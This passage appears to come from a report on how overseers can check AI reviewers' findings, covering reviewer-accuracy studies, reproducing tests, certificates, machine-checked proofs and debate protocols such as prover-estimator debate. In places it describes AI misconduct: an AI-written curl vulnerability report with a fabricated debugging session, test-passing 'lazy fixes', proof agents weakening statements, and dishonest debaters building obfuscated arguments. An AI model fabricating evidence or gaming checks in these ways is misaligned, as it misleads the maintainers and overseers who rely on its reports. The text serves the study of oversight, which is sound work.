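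The same study has more direct evidence about extra findings. It includes a set of 50 pull requests for which experts had listed 136 issues. The researchers grouped the comments from 20 AI tools that matched nothing on the list, and found 41 concerns that at least three independent families of tools had raised. Many of the most common ones turned out to be genuine bugs:

- Ten tools noticed that a piece of code for ordering page elements was off by one.
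- Six noticed that a program assumed a value was present without checking, and could crash if it was missing.
- Five noticed that a page displayed raw HTML without cleaning it, which would let an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser.

Other concerns that the tools shared were valid but trivial, and the experts may have left them out deliberately. Agreement between tools isn't proof, but the experts' list was clearly incomplete, and people who reviewed the same 50 pull requests again kept finding real issues that the previous pass had missed. The list also had errors. For example, one entry objected to a method that the programmer had left unfinished on purpose.

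Most of the researchers work for Martian, the company that maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks. They disclose this, and the code and expert-written list are public.

### How the matching rule changes the count

The number of extra findings depends on what counts as a match. Suppose one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another says that its colours are hard to tell apart. These comments match if they only need to have the same target, but not if they need to make the same criticism. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the human criticisms by the looser standard and 46% by the stricter one.

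Wu counted comments as matches if they approached the same concern from a related angle, which partly explains why the AI appeared to recover 85% of human concerns in that study. A loose rule shortens the list of extra findings, but only by treating unchecked claims as if someone had agreed with them. In the Figure 2 example, the complaint about colours would count as confirmed because someone else had complained about error bars. An overseer who wants to use matches as evidence should therefore require both comments to make the same criticism.

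Researchers usually leave the matching to an AI model, which also makes mistakes. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it correctly classified 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the dissimilar ones, and the researchers corrected their estimates for these error rates.

### What the AI reviewers missed

An AI reviewer whose extra findings are mostly right can still miss a lot. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied instruction files, which contain plain-text instructions for how AI coding agents should behave in a particular project. No compiler or test can check whether these instructions are true, necessary or safe, so review is the only safeguard.

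The researchers collected concerns that human reviewers had raised about these files and confirmed that they were well founded. They then gave three AI products the same changes, along with the full project. Of the 1,912 human concerns, OpenCode raised 3.9%, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%, and the three together raised 6.9%. The matching rule was strict: a judge had to quote a passage from the AI's review that raised the same concern in the same direction. A third of Codex's reviews were also very short dismissals. A looser rule and more effort would probably have increased these numbers, but they seem unlikely to close a gap of more than 90%.

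The AI reviewers were best at checking things against the project, such as whether a command would run, and worst at judging whether an instruction should exist at all. Human reviewers asked, for example, whether a file that only listed the project's dependencies was useful. Of 146 concerns about such low-value content, Claude Code caught one and the other two products caught none.

The AI sometimes described a flaw as a strength. One instruction file referred to an old folder that did not exist. A human reviewer pointed this out, but OpenCode listed the folder structure as one of the file's strengths.

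The missed concerns were not trivial, since developers acted on 71% of the concerns that all three products missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one caught. Both figures are inflated because the researchers relied partly on developers' actions to decide which concerns were well founded, but that doesn't obviously explain the difference. Yang and colleagues also looked at 139 pull requests in which AI wrote an instruction file and both humans and AI reviewed it. In 109 of them, a human caught at least one substantive concern that the AI missed.

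An overseer should therefore keep their own list even when the AI's additions to it prove reliable. The results for *Nature*-family papers are compatible with those for instruction files, because the former measure how often the points an AI raises are correct and the latter measure how much it misses.

### When a finding is worth showing to someone

Checking findings takes time, and people stop paying attention to a reviewer that raises too many doubtful ones. OpenAI therefore built its code reviewer to favour precision over recall. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers will bypass a slow or noisy safeguard, so a reviewer that finds slightly fewer bugs but keeps their trust protects them better. By October 2025 the system was reviewing every pull request within OpenAI and more than 100,000 external ones a day.

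Their rule is that a comment should appear only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Let *P* be the probability that the comment is correct, *S* the cost it saves if it is, *V* the cost of checking it, and *F* the extra damage done by a false alarm. The comment is worth showing if

*P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *F* > 0,

which rearranges to

*P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 5, and catching a minor bug early saves an hour. The comment is worth showing if it has more than a 23% chance of being right. For a serious bug that would take 40 hours to repair later, the threshold falls below 1%. A single cutoff for all findings would therefore either show developers too many minor findings or hide serious ones worth checking.

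The time needed to check a finding matters just as much. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz described several occasions when she thought the reviewer's comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of investigation that it was right. If checking takes an hour, the minor bug in the example is not worth reporting at any probability below 100%, while the serious one is still worth reporting at 3%. She also said that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge comments on code they do not maintain. An overseer with an extra finding is in much the same position.

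### Whether a developer's response settles the matter

Because expert checking is expensive, OpenAI also tracks whether developers act on the reviewer's comments. Developers change the code in response to 52.7% of them. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea for their main benchmark and applied it to more than 500,000 pull requests. They counted a suggestion as useful if the developer acted on it and as a false alarm if not.

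A developer who ignores a comment may still think it is right. The problem may be too small to fix now, or the fix may come in a later pull request that the benchmark doesn't connect to the comment. Often nobody has read the comment, since more than half of the pull requests in the data showed no human activity after the AI's review. The benchmark leaves those out by default, but it doesn't show whether an active developer considered a comment and rejected it. If Trębacz had trusted her first impression, her response would have counted as evidence against several correct comments.

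A developer acting on a comment doesn't prove that the comment was right either. Developers may accept a harmless but pointless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing. According to Trębacz and colleagues, developers often make the change with Codex, and the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. Accepting a comment may then take very little effort or thought. Trębacz reports that some people have begun to rely on the reviewer as a guarantee, and the more they do so, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a comment was right.

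Among the 11 tools that engineers checked by hand, developers tended to act more often on suggestions from the tools with more accurate comments (rank correlation 0.69). How often developers act on a tool's suggestions is therefore useful for comparing tools over thousands of comments, but not for deciding whether a particular extra finding is real.

The share of review comments followed by code changes can be hard to interpret. Developers changed the code after 46% of the comments OpenAI's reviewer left on pull requests written entirely by the Codex agent, and after 53% of those it left on human-written ones. The reviewer might be less accurate on AI-written code, or people might care less about polishing code they didn't write.

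### What deleted findings cost

A reviewer can increase its precision by deleting findings that seem doubtful, but precision doesn't measure how many real findings are lost. Suppose a reviewer has 100 findings, of which 60 are real, and a filter removes 50, of which 20 are real. Precision rises from 60% to 80%, because 40 of the remaining 50 are real, but a third of the real findings have been deleted.

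Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, describes the general problem. The reported error rate is

(wrong findings kept) / (all findings kept),

so the filter that decides what to keep also decides what the error rate is about. Real findings that it removed appear in neither number. In an early version of Kwon's own review system, requiring models from different families to agree lowered the error rate but cut the number of accepted findings from 8 to 6. Kwon presents this as an anecdote and not as a result.

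Deleting every AI finding without a human counterpart would be an especially poor filter. Applied to the 100 AI criticisms of *Nature*-family papers, it would remove 21 correct criticisms along with 5 wrong ones, which would make the output much less useful and raise precision by less than one percentage point.

Kwon quotes one production tool's instructions, according to which removing a correct comment "silently destroys a real finding", while leaving in an incorrect one takes up a few seconds of the reader's time. Given Trębacz's hour, a few seconds is optimistic, so some filtering is reasonable. But whoever filters should keep a record of the findings they remove and check some of them. Kwon thinks a review should not count as complete until someone has done this.

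### A procedure for sorting extra findings

An overseer with hundreds of extra findings and limited time can begin by merging duplicates. In Wu's study, ten AI reviewers produced an average of 94 comments per paper, which software reduced to 29 distinct concerns by grouping comments with similar wording. (The average of 29 false alarms per paper was counted before grouping, so there were probably fewer distinct extra concerns.) Without this step, the overseer would repeatedly spend time on an error that several models share, and could mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. The overseer should keep the original comments attached to each group in case the software has combined two different problems.

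Next, the overseer can rank the findings by severity. Wu's tool multiplies the number of reviewers who raised a concern by a severity weight of 1 for minor, 2 for moderate and 3 for major. If the reviewers disagree about severity, it uses the average of the mean weight and the highest weight. The ten top-ranked groups contained 56% of the human concerns that the AI had caught, compared with 28% for ten groups chosen at random. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the tool ranks concerns that humans also had highly. For extra findings, multiplying by the number of reviewers can place minor points above major flaws. A minor point that four reviewers raised scores 4, while a major flaw that only one noticed scores 3. It is safer to rank by severity first and use the number of reviewers to break ties.

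The AI's own severity labels are a rough guide. In Wu's study, the AI's label differed from the human label in 332 cases, and the AI's was higher in 233 of them. The overseer can use the labels to choose which findings to check first, but not to judge whether a finding is true.

The overseer can check all the most severe findings and a random sample of the rest. The sample has to be random because findings that look interesting or easy to verify may be right more or less often than the others. A full check means going back to the code or document and, where possible, consulting someone who knows the field. Findings that come with a test or proof that settles them need much less of the overseer's time.

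Suppose 300 extra findings remain after merging, 40 of them severe. The overseer checks all 40 and finds that 30 are real. Of the other 260, the overseer checks 65 at random and finds that 39, or 60%, are real. The estimated number of real findings is

30 + 260 × 0.60 = 186,

or 62% of the total. Only the 260 contribute sampling error. If *N* is their number, *n* the number checked and *p* the share found to be real, the standard error of the estimate is about

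*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 − *n*/*N*)),

which here is 13.7. The 95% confidence interval runs about 27 findings either way, from 159 to 213, so the overseer can report that between 53% and 71% of the extra findings are real.

This interval is too narrow if the findings come in groups. Ten findings about the same document may all be wrong because the AI misread one page, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single finding. Kwon had this problem when comparing review methods on 24 runs that covered only eight test cases. One apparent improvement had a *p*-value of 0.017 when the analysis treated the runs as independent, but 0.0625 when it treated the case as the unit, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. An overseer should calculate the uncertainty from the number of documents as well as the number of findings, and spread the sample across many documents.

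The interval also assumes that the person checking is always right. To measure how often they are, the overseer can mix in some findings already known to be true or false. Kwon tested an AI scorer this way, and it rejected all 12 invented claims and kept 11 of 12 real ones. If a checker accepts a share *a* of real findings and rejects a share *r* of false ones, the observed share *q* can be corrected to

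(*q* + *r* − 1) / (*a* + *r* − 1).

Kim and colleagues used this formula to correct for their matching model's mistakes. If the checker in the example accepts 90% of real findings and rejects 80% of false ones, the observed 60% becomes 57%. The correction is only as good as the known examples, and planted errors may be easier or harder to judge than the AI's natural ones. The bugs in the CriticGPT experiment, for example, were deliberately made harder to spot.

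The estimate can also help the overseer decide what to do with the 195 unchecked findings. If they are minor bugs with the costs assumed earlier, each is worth checking when its chance of being real exceeds 23%. The estimated 60% is well above that. If the sample had shown only 10%, the overseer could reasonably leave the rest unread, keep them on file as unverified, and report how many there were. The overseer needs a new estimate when the reviewer changes. Zhang and colleagues detected eight sudden shifts in the performance of six tools within about two months, and five coincided with updates the vendors had announced.

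## When can a proposal carry evidence that the overseer can check?

Investigating extra findings one at a time uses much of the time that an AI reviewer was supposed to save. The overseer can instead require the system to supply evidence, so that a bug report comes with an input that triggers the bug, and a theorem with a proof that a computer can check. The overseer then doesn't have to redo the work or know how the system did it. This works well in software and mathematics, where AI systems now supply such evidence on a large scale. But somebody still has to decide whether the bug matters and whether the theorem is the one they wanted.

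The weakest form of evidence is a *reproducing test*, which shows what a program does on one input. A *certificate*, such as one showing that a number is prime, lets the overseer confirm an answer with a short calculation. A *machine-checked proof* can cover every possible case, even when there are far too many to test.

### Tests that reproduce a bug

Suppose an online shop shows ten products per page. Its program calculates the number of pages by dividing the number of products by 10, dropping the remainder and adding 1. That correctly gives 3 pages for 21 products. An AI reviewer reports that the result is wrong when the products fill the last page exactly, and supplies a test in which 20 products should give 2 pages. The overseer runs the test, and it fails because the program returns 3. The AI then proposes fixing this by adding 9 to the number of products, dividing by 10 and dropping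 the remainder. For 20 products this gives 2, and the test passes.

The overseer can do this check in seconds without understanding the program, but they need to trust that the test ran on the real program and that 2 is the right answer. The test shows that the program was wrong when there were 20 products and that the fix corrects that case. A fix that returned 2 for exactly 20 products and changed nothing else would also pass.

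| Products | Pages needed | Original program | Proper fix | Lazy fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The overseer can expose the lazy fix by testing it with numbers that the AI did not choose, such as 30. The first row is harder to check because the proper fix changes what an empty shop displays, and no test can show whether that change is right until somebody decides whether an empty shop should have one blank page or none.

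Crashes are simpler, because almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash, and software can detect a crash automatically. A wrong page count triggers no automatic alert. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes *logic bugs* as violations of the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to write the rule down before anyone can test for such a bug.

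The overseer also has to run the test personally, because a pasted record of a crash is just another claim. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI-generated report to curl, the widely used data-transfer program that Stenberg leads. The report included a debugging session and the contents of the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on. The session and the register contents were made up, the crash did not happen, and the faulty function did not exist.

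### How many reported vulnerabilities are real

The largest public records concern *vulnerabilities*, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic (2026) publishes a vulnerability disclosure dashboard with counts of those its Claude models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, trying to reproduce each one, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. An earlier Anthropic update covered 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from the same firms, judged 90.6% of these real but only 62.4% high or critical.

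A program's maintainers may judge a claimed vulnerability differently. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, along with inputs to reproduce them. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining one would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

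| Who checked | Findings | Real problem | Stricter verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firms, all reviewed findings | 6,376 | 94.2% | not given |
| Mostly outside firms, findings the AI rated high or critical | 1,752 | 90.6% | 62.4% high or critical |
| curl's maintainers | 45 | 91% | 11% a vulnerability |

The three groups found similar shares of real problems. The figure for curl is low because it counts only problems that put someone at risk. Running the input shows that the program misbehaves, but not whether an attacker could get that input to the program or gain anything by doing so. The 11% is also partly due to circumstances, since the AI itself had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity and curl had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability.

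The 94.2% is also generous because it includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The programme prioritises severe findings, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them, or 12%. The security firm Trail of Bits, which runs a similar programme across 70 projects, lists 2,036 reported bugs and 466 merged fixes, or 23%. Both shares should rise as maintainers work through the backlog.

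That backlog is now the main difficulty. Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. He quotes an estimate from Contrast Security for one AI scan of a large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

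Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. Many submitters can't answer follow-up questions. Valsorda's *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) argues that reports from strangers have lost most of their value because maintainers can run the same AI models themselves. Finding possible bugs is now easy, and the bottleneck is working out which are real.

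A sender can do more of the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Outside firms do similar filtering for Anthropic, but 63% of the findings Anthropic has reported went to maintainers without that independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them unfiltered.

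### Certificates

A test can show that something happens, but not that nothing better exists. For some problems, a certificate can show that no better solution exists. Suppose a workshop earns $30 on each chair and $20 on each stool. It can make at most four items a day, including at most two chairs. An AI proposes making two chairs and two stools, which earns $100, and claims that no other schedule earns more.

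The AI's certificate consists of two numbers: $20 for every item, plus $10 extra for every chair. The overseer first checks that these add up to the right profits, which they do, since a chair comes to $30 and a stool to $20. No schedule can include more than four items or more than two chairs, so no schedule can earn more than

4 × $20 + 2 × $10 = $100.

The overseer could have tried every schedule for this workshop, but not for a factory with thousands of products. Checking a certificate for the factory would still take only simple arithmetic, however long the AI had searched for the numbers. The overseer has to trust the arithmetic and the figures in the problem. The certificate proves that $100 is the maximum given those figures, but not that customers will buy the stools.

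Certificates like this one exist for every problem in which profits and limits simply add up, provided that a best schedule exists and the workshop can make fractions of an item. If it can make only whole items, there may be no certificate this simple. The open *P versus NP* problem concerns how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check one. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally describes P = NP as the idea that everything efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable. Most computer scientists believe that P = NP is false.

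### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it. According to Anthropic's post on formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq, is software that checks proofs automatically. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the *kernel* accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps. The overseer therefore has to trust the kernel but not the AI that wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the AI can try again.

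Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement and proved it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each one exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all.

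The guarantee covers only the parts of each library that the test programs use, and it applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. It rules out crashes but does not show that the results are correct, so a program that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy it. Claude patched some of the libraries before proving anything about them, so somebody also needs to check that the patches did not remove anything useful.

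Google DeepMind has proved more ambitious properties of Signal, the encrypted messaging system. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proofs show, among other things, that stealing today's keys does not let an attacker read past messages. They depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which define the security properties and how the processor behaves. That is 0.4% of the length of the proof, but at 50 lines a page it would still fill more than 500 pages.

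In mathematics, the part to check can be much shorter than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. To rely on a Lean proof of it, a mathematician has to confirm that the Lean statement says the same thing, but doesn't have to follow the argument. Theorems about less familiar objects take longer to check, because the mathematician also has to confirm each object's definition.

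### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for the formal verification company Runtime Verification, give an example from a test of AI models that translate mathematics into Lean. The input was a deliberately false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The AI's translation specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable.

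Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that produced Lean versions of graduate-level statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original, so at least about a third of the statements Lean accepted meant something else. AI judges can help, but in a study of AI-written specifications for another verification tool, they missed a quarter of the failures.

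Proofs about software can also go wrong when an AI writes its own model of the program. Researchers asked Claude to model how Etcd, a database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Program descriptions written by leading AI models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the real program. Anthropic's proofs for the 123 libraries avoid much of this risk because they are about the compiled code itself.

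A few easy checks help. The overseer can ask for an example that satisfies all the premises, which would have exposed the problem with 3^*x* = 5. They can compare the model with the real program by running both on the same inputs. They can also settle the statement before the AI starts on the proof, because an agent rewarded for finished proofs has a reason to make the statement easier to prove. In the Signal project, people guided the writing of the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification.

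People can also misunderstand what a correct proof covers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says that OpenAI had formulated its results fully in Lean. But The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published claim was narrower than the announced one, and that OpenAI would not claim the prize.

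In software, the misunderstanding is often about which parts have proofs. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes a decade of projects in which the large verified components stayed free of bugs, while bugs kept appearing in the unverified code that connected them to everything else. Users and developers often found these bugs through ordinary testing and code reading, which verified software still needs.

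### Why advice rarely comes with proof

All of these methods need a precise claim and an agreed rule for what counts as correct. "You should take the job in Lyon" has neither. Whether it is good advice depends on how the job turns out, what would have happened otherwise, and how much the person cares about money, friends and the weather. An AI can support parts of its case with facts the person can look up, such as the salary and typical rents. The person could confirm every fact and still disagree with the recommendation, because it depends on how much weight each fact deserves.

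Strategies have the same problem, and they also depend on predictions. An AI that proposes staggering a town's school and office hours could supply a traffic simulation. The overseer could rerun it and confirm that simulated traffic falls by 12%, but this wouldn't show that real traffic would fall as much. Researchers could compare the Etcd model with the real program in an afternoon, whereas the council would have to carry out the plan to compare the simulation with the real town.

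Value judgements remain even when the evidence is excellent. The curl maintainers could see exactly what their program did in the 36 cases they classed as ordinary bugs, but they still had to decide how much risk made a bug a vulnerability. People can sometimes turn such a judgement into a rule, such as by giving a hospital a formula that scores every possible budget. An AI could then supply a certificate that its budget scores highest, but anyone who disagreed about what the hospital should value would object to the formula.

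## How could debate let a weaker judge check a claim piece by piece?

*Debate* is a way of checking proposals that come without a test or a proof. One AI system defends the proposal, another attacks it, and they narrow the dispute until it depends on one small claim that the judge can settle. The attacker can win by exposing a flaw and doesn't need a rival proposal, so debate can still work when the overseer has nothing to compare the proposal with. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems whose work people can't judge directly. Later theory shows that debate can be efficient when an argument would still hold despite a few errors, but not when every step has to be right.

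### Narrowing a dispute

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a large pull request. The reviewing AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI that wrote the code traces the function step by step to show that the value is correct. The reviewer then disputes a single step, a call to a function from an outside library. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version and decide who is right without understanding the rest of the code.

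The original rules are more symmetrical. Both debaters answer a question, possibly in the same way, and then take turns making short statements. The judge chooses the debater that gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's win is the other's loss. Papers on debate usually call the two systems Alice and Bob. In the 2018 example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. Alice could have made the passport objection without proposing another destination.

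A debater can win by refuting any one of the opponent's points, even if the others stand. This keeps the debate short, because the judge follows only one line of argument. The judge takes the rest on trust, since a strong opponent would have attacked the weakest part of the case. But if a case combines many weak pieces of evidence, refuting one of them shouldn't defeat it. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

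For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. She has to give separate counts for the two halves of the range, and says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The true counts are 15 and 10, so Bob disputes the second. Alice then splits that half, and Bob again picks the part with the wrong count. After at most seven splits, Alice is defending the claim that one number, say 91, is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. The judge has only had to add up a few counts and check one number. For a count of the primes up to a trillion, 40 splits would be enough.

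Complexity theory makes this more general. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can handle problems in the class NP, where a right answer comes with evidence that is quick to check. Irving and colleagues show that two perfect debaters would let the same judge handle every problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP. PSPACE includes finding the best moves in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The hope that debate will work in practice rests on a less certain claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

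The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error, and the judge can't help with that.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both debaters know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

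Suppose the question is whether a number hundreds of digits long is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that it is not, but doesn't reveal any factors. Alice claims that the number is prime, splits the possible factors into intervals, and says of each interval that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but to identify it he would have to find a factor, which is infeasible for a well-chosen number of this size. He can only guess, and will almost certainly pick an interval about which Alice is right.

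Logic gives a way to do this in other subjects. Let *F* be a false statement, and let *A* be a statement that, as far as either debater knows, is equally likely to be true or false. Alice supports *F* with two claims: that *A* is true, and that if *A* is true then so is *F*. If *A* is true, only the second claim is wrong. If *A* is false, only the first is wrong, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So exactly one claim is wrong, and nobody knows which. Alice can split each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, and only one is false.

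An honest Bob can say only that each claim has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably sound, the other says it probably contains a mistake, and nearly every step the judge checks turns out to be fine.

The problem arose in debates between people about physics questions. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every question they were studying. Honest arguments were hard to tell apart from these because they were also long and depended on many steps. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers considered unreasonable. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough that random checks would find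 a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win with limited computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the pull request, the author would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

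### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, Alice, the *prover*, splits a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each one is true, but doesn't have to find the flaw himself. Alice then picks a sub-claim and claims that Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The next round is about that sub-claim, and a human judges the last round.

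Alice earns points by exposing inconsistencies. Suppose Bob has said that a claim is 30% likely to be true, but Bob's probabilities for its parts imply 80%. If Alice has already called the 30% too low, Alice gains in proportion to the gap. Alice's expected gain in a round is

*w* × *a* × (*m* − *p*),

where *p* is Bob's earlier estimate for the claim and *m* is the probability that Bob's estimates for its parts imply. The value of *a* is 1 if Alice called *p* too low, −1 if Alice called it too high, and 0 if Alice accepted it. In the last round, the human's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) replaces *m*. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The weight *w* increases from round to round, so that when Bob's errors finally come to light, the penalty outweighs anything Bob gained from them earlier. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with Alice's answer.

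This leaves Alice with little to gain from obfuscation. Suppose she splits a false claim into 100 parts that must all be true for the claim to hold, and exactly one is false. Neither debater knows which one, so Bob gives each part a 99% chance of being true. The part Alice chooses to challenge is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and Alice gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't gain by challenging, at least on average over many questions.

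The same estimates can also defeat a true argument. Suppose all 100 parts are true, so the claim is true. A dishonest Bob can still say that exactly one part is false and that each has a 1% chance of being the false one. These estimates imply that the claim is false, yet each is wrong by only one percentage point, so Alice again gains almost nothing. Because the two situations look nearly the same from outside, the protocol has to reject both arguments to be safe.

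An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that small errors can't overturn. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, even if the errors coincide in the most damaging way. In the example with 100 parts, an ε of 1% is enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ is 100. Suppose instead that a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. That majority is certain to be overturned only if each supporting study has at least a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

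Stability affects only whether Alice can win with a true claim. Bob can defeat a false claim whether or not the argument is stable, so an unstable argument can make debate useless but not unsafe. To make her argument stable in the pull request example, Alice would have to supply so many overlapping tests that the code would still probably work even if any one of them proved little.

Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary for other researchers, praising the mathematics but saying that the protocol does not solve the original examples. She had asked how to tell honest arguments with many necessary steps from obfuscated ones, and this protocol rejects both. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of honest arguments it rejects, since one bad step ruins a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked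 proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate for less exact ones.

The first version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed in a revision of July 2026. The corrected proof allows Bob's computing effort to grow in proportion to 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. For 99 parts, that factor has 90 digits, so the guarantee is useful only when Alice splits claims into a few parts at a time.

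### Rejecting arguments that one error would overturn

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give it these rules:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question.
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as a majority vote, turns these answers into a conclusion. Alice loses immediately if the conclusion differs from Alice's earlier answer, or if people can't easily verify that the sub-claims settle the claim.
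3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in Alice's answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using odds that come from the same calculation. This becomes the new claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
5. After *d* rounds, a human judges the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if the human agrees with Alice's answer to it, and otherwise Bob wins.

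Suppose people would accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers on it were correct and supported it. Alice says that two thirds of them meet this test, but in truth no more than half do. At least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers must then be ones that Alice has wrongly counted as support. If Bob picks at random from the two thirds that Alice counted, the chance of hitting one of the wrong ones is at least

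(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Bob doesn't need to know anything about the papers to do this.

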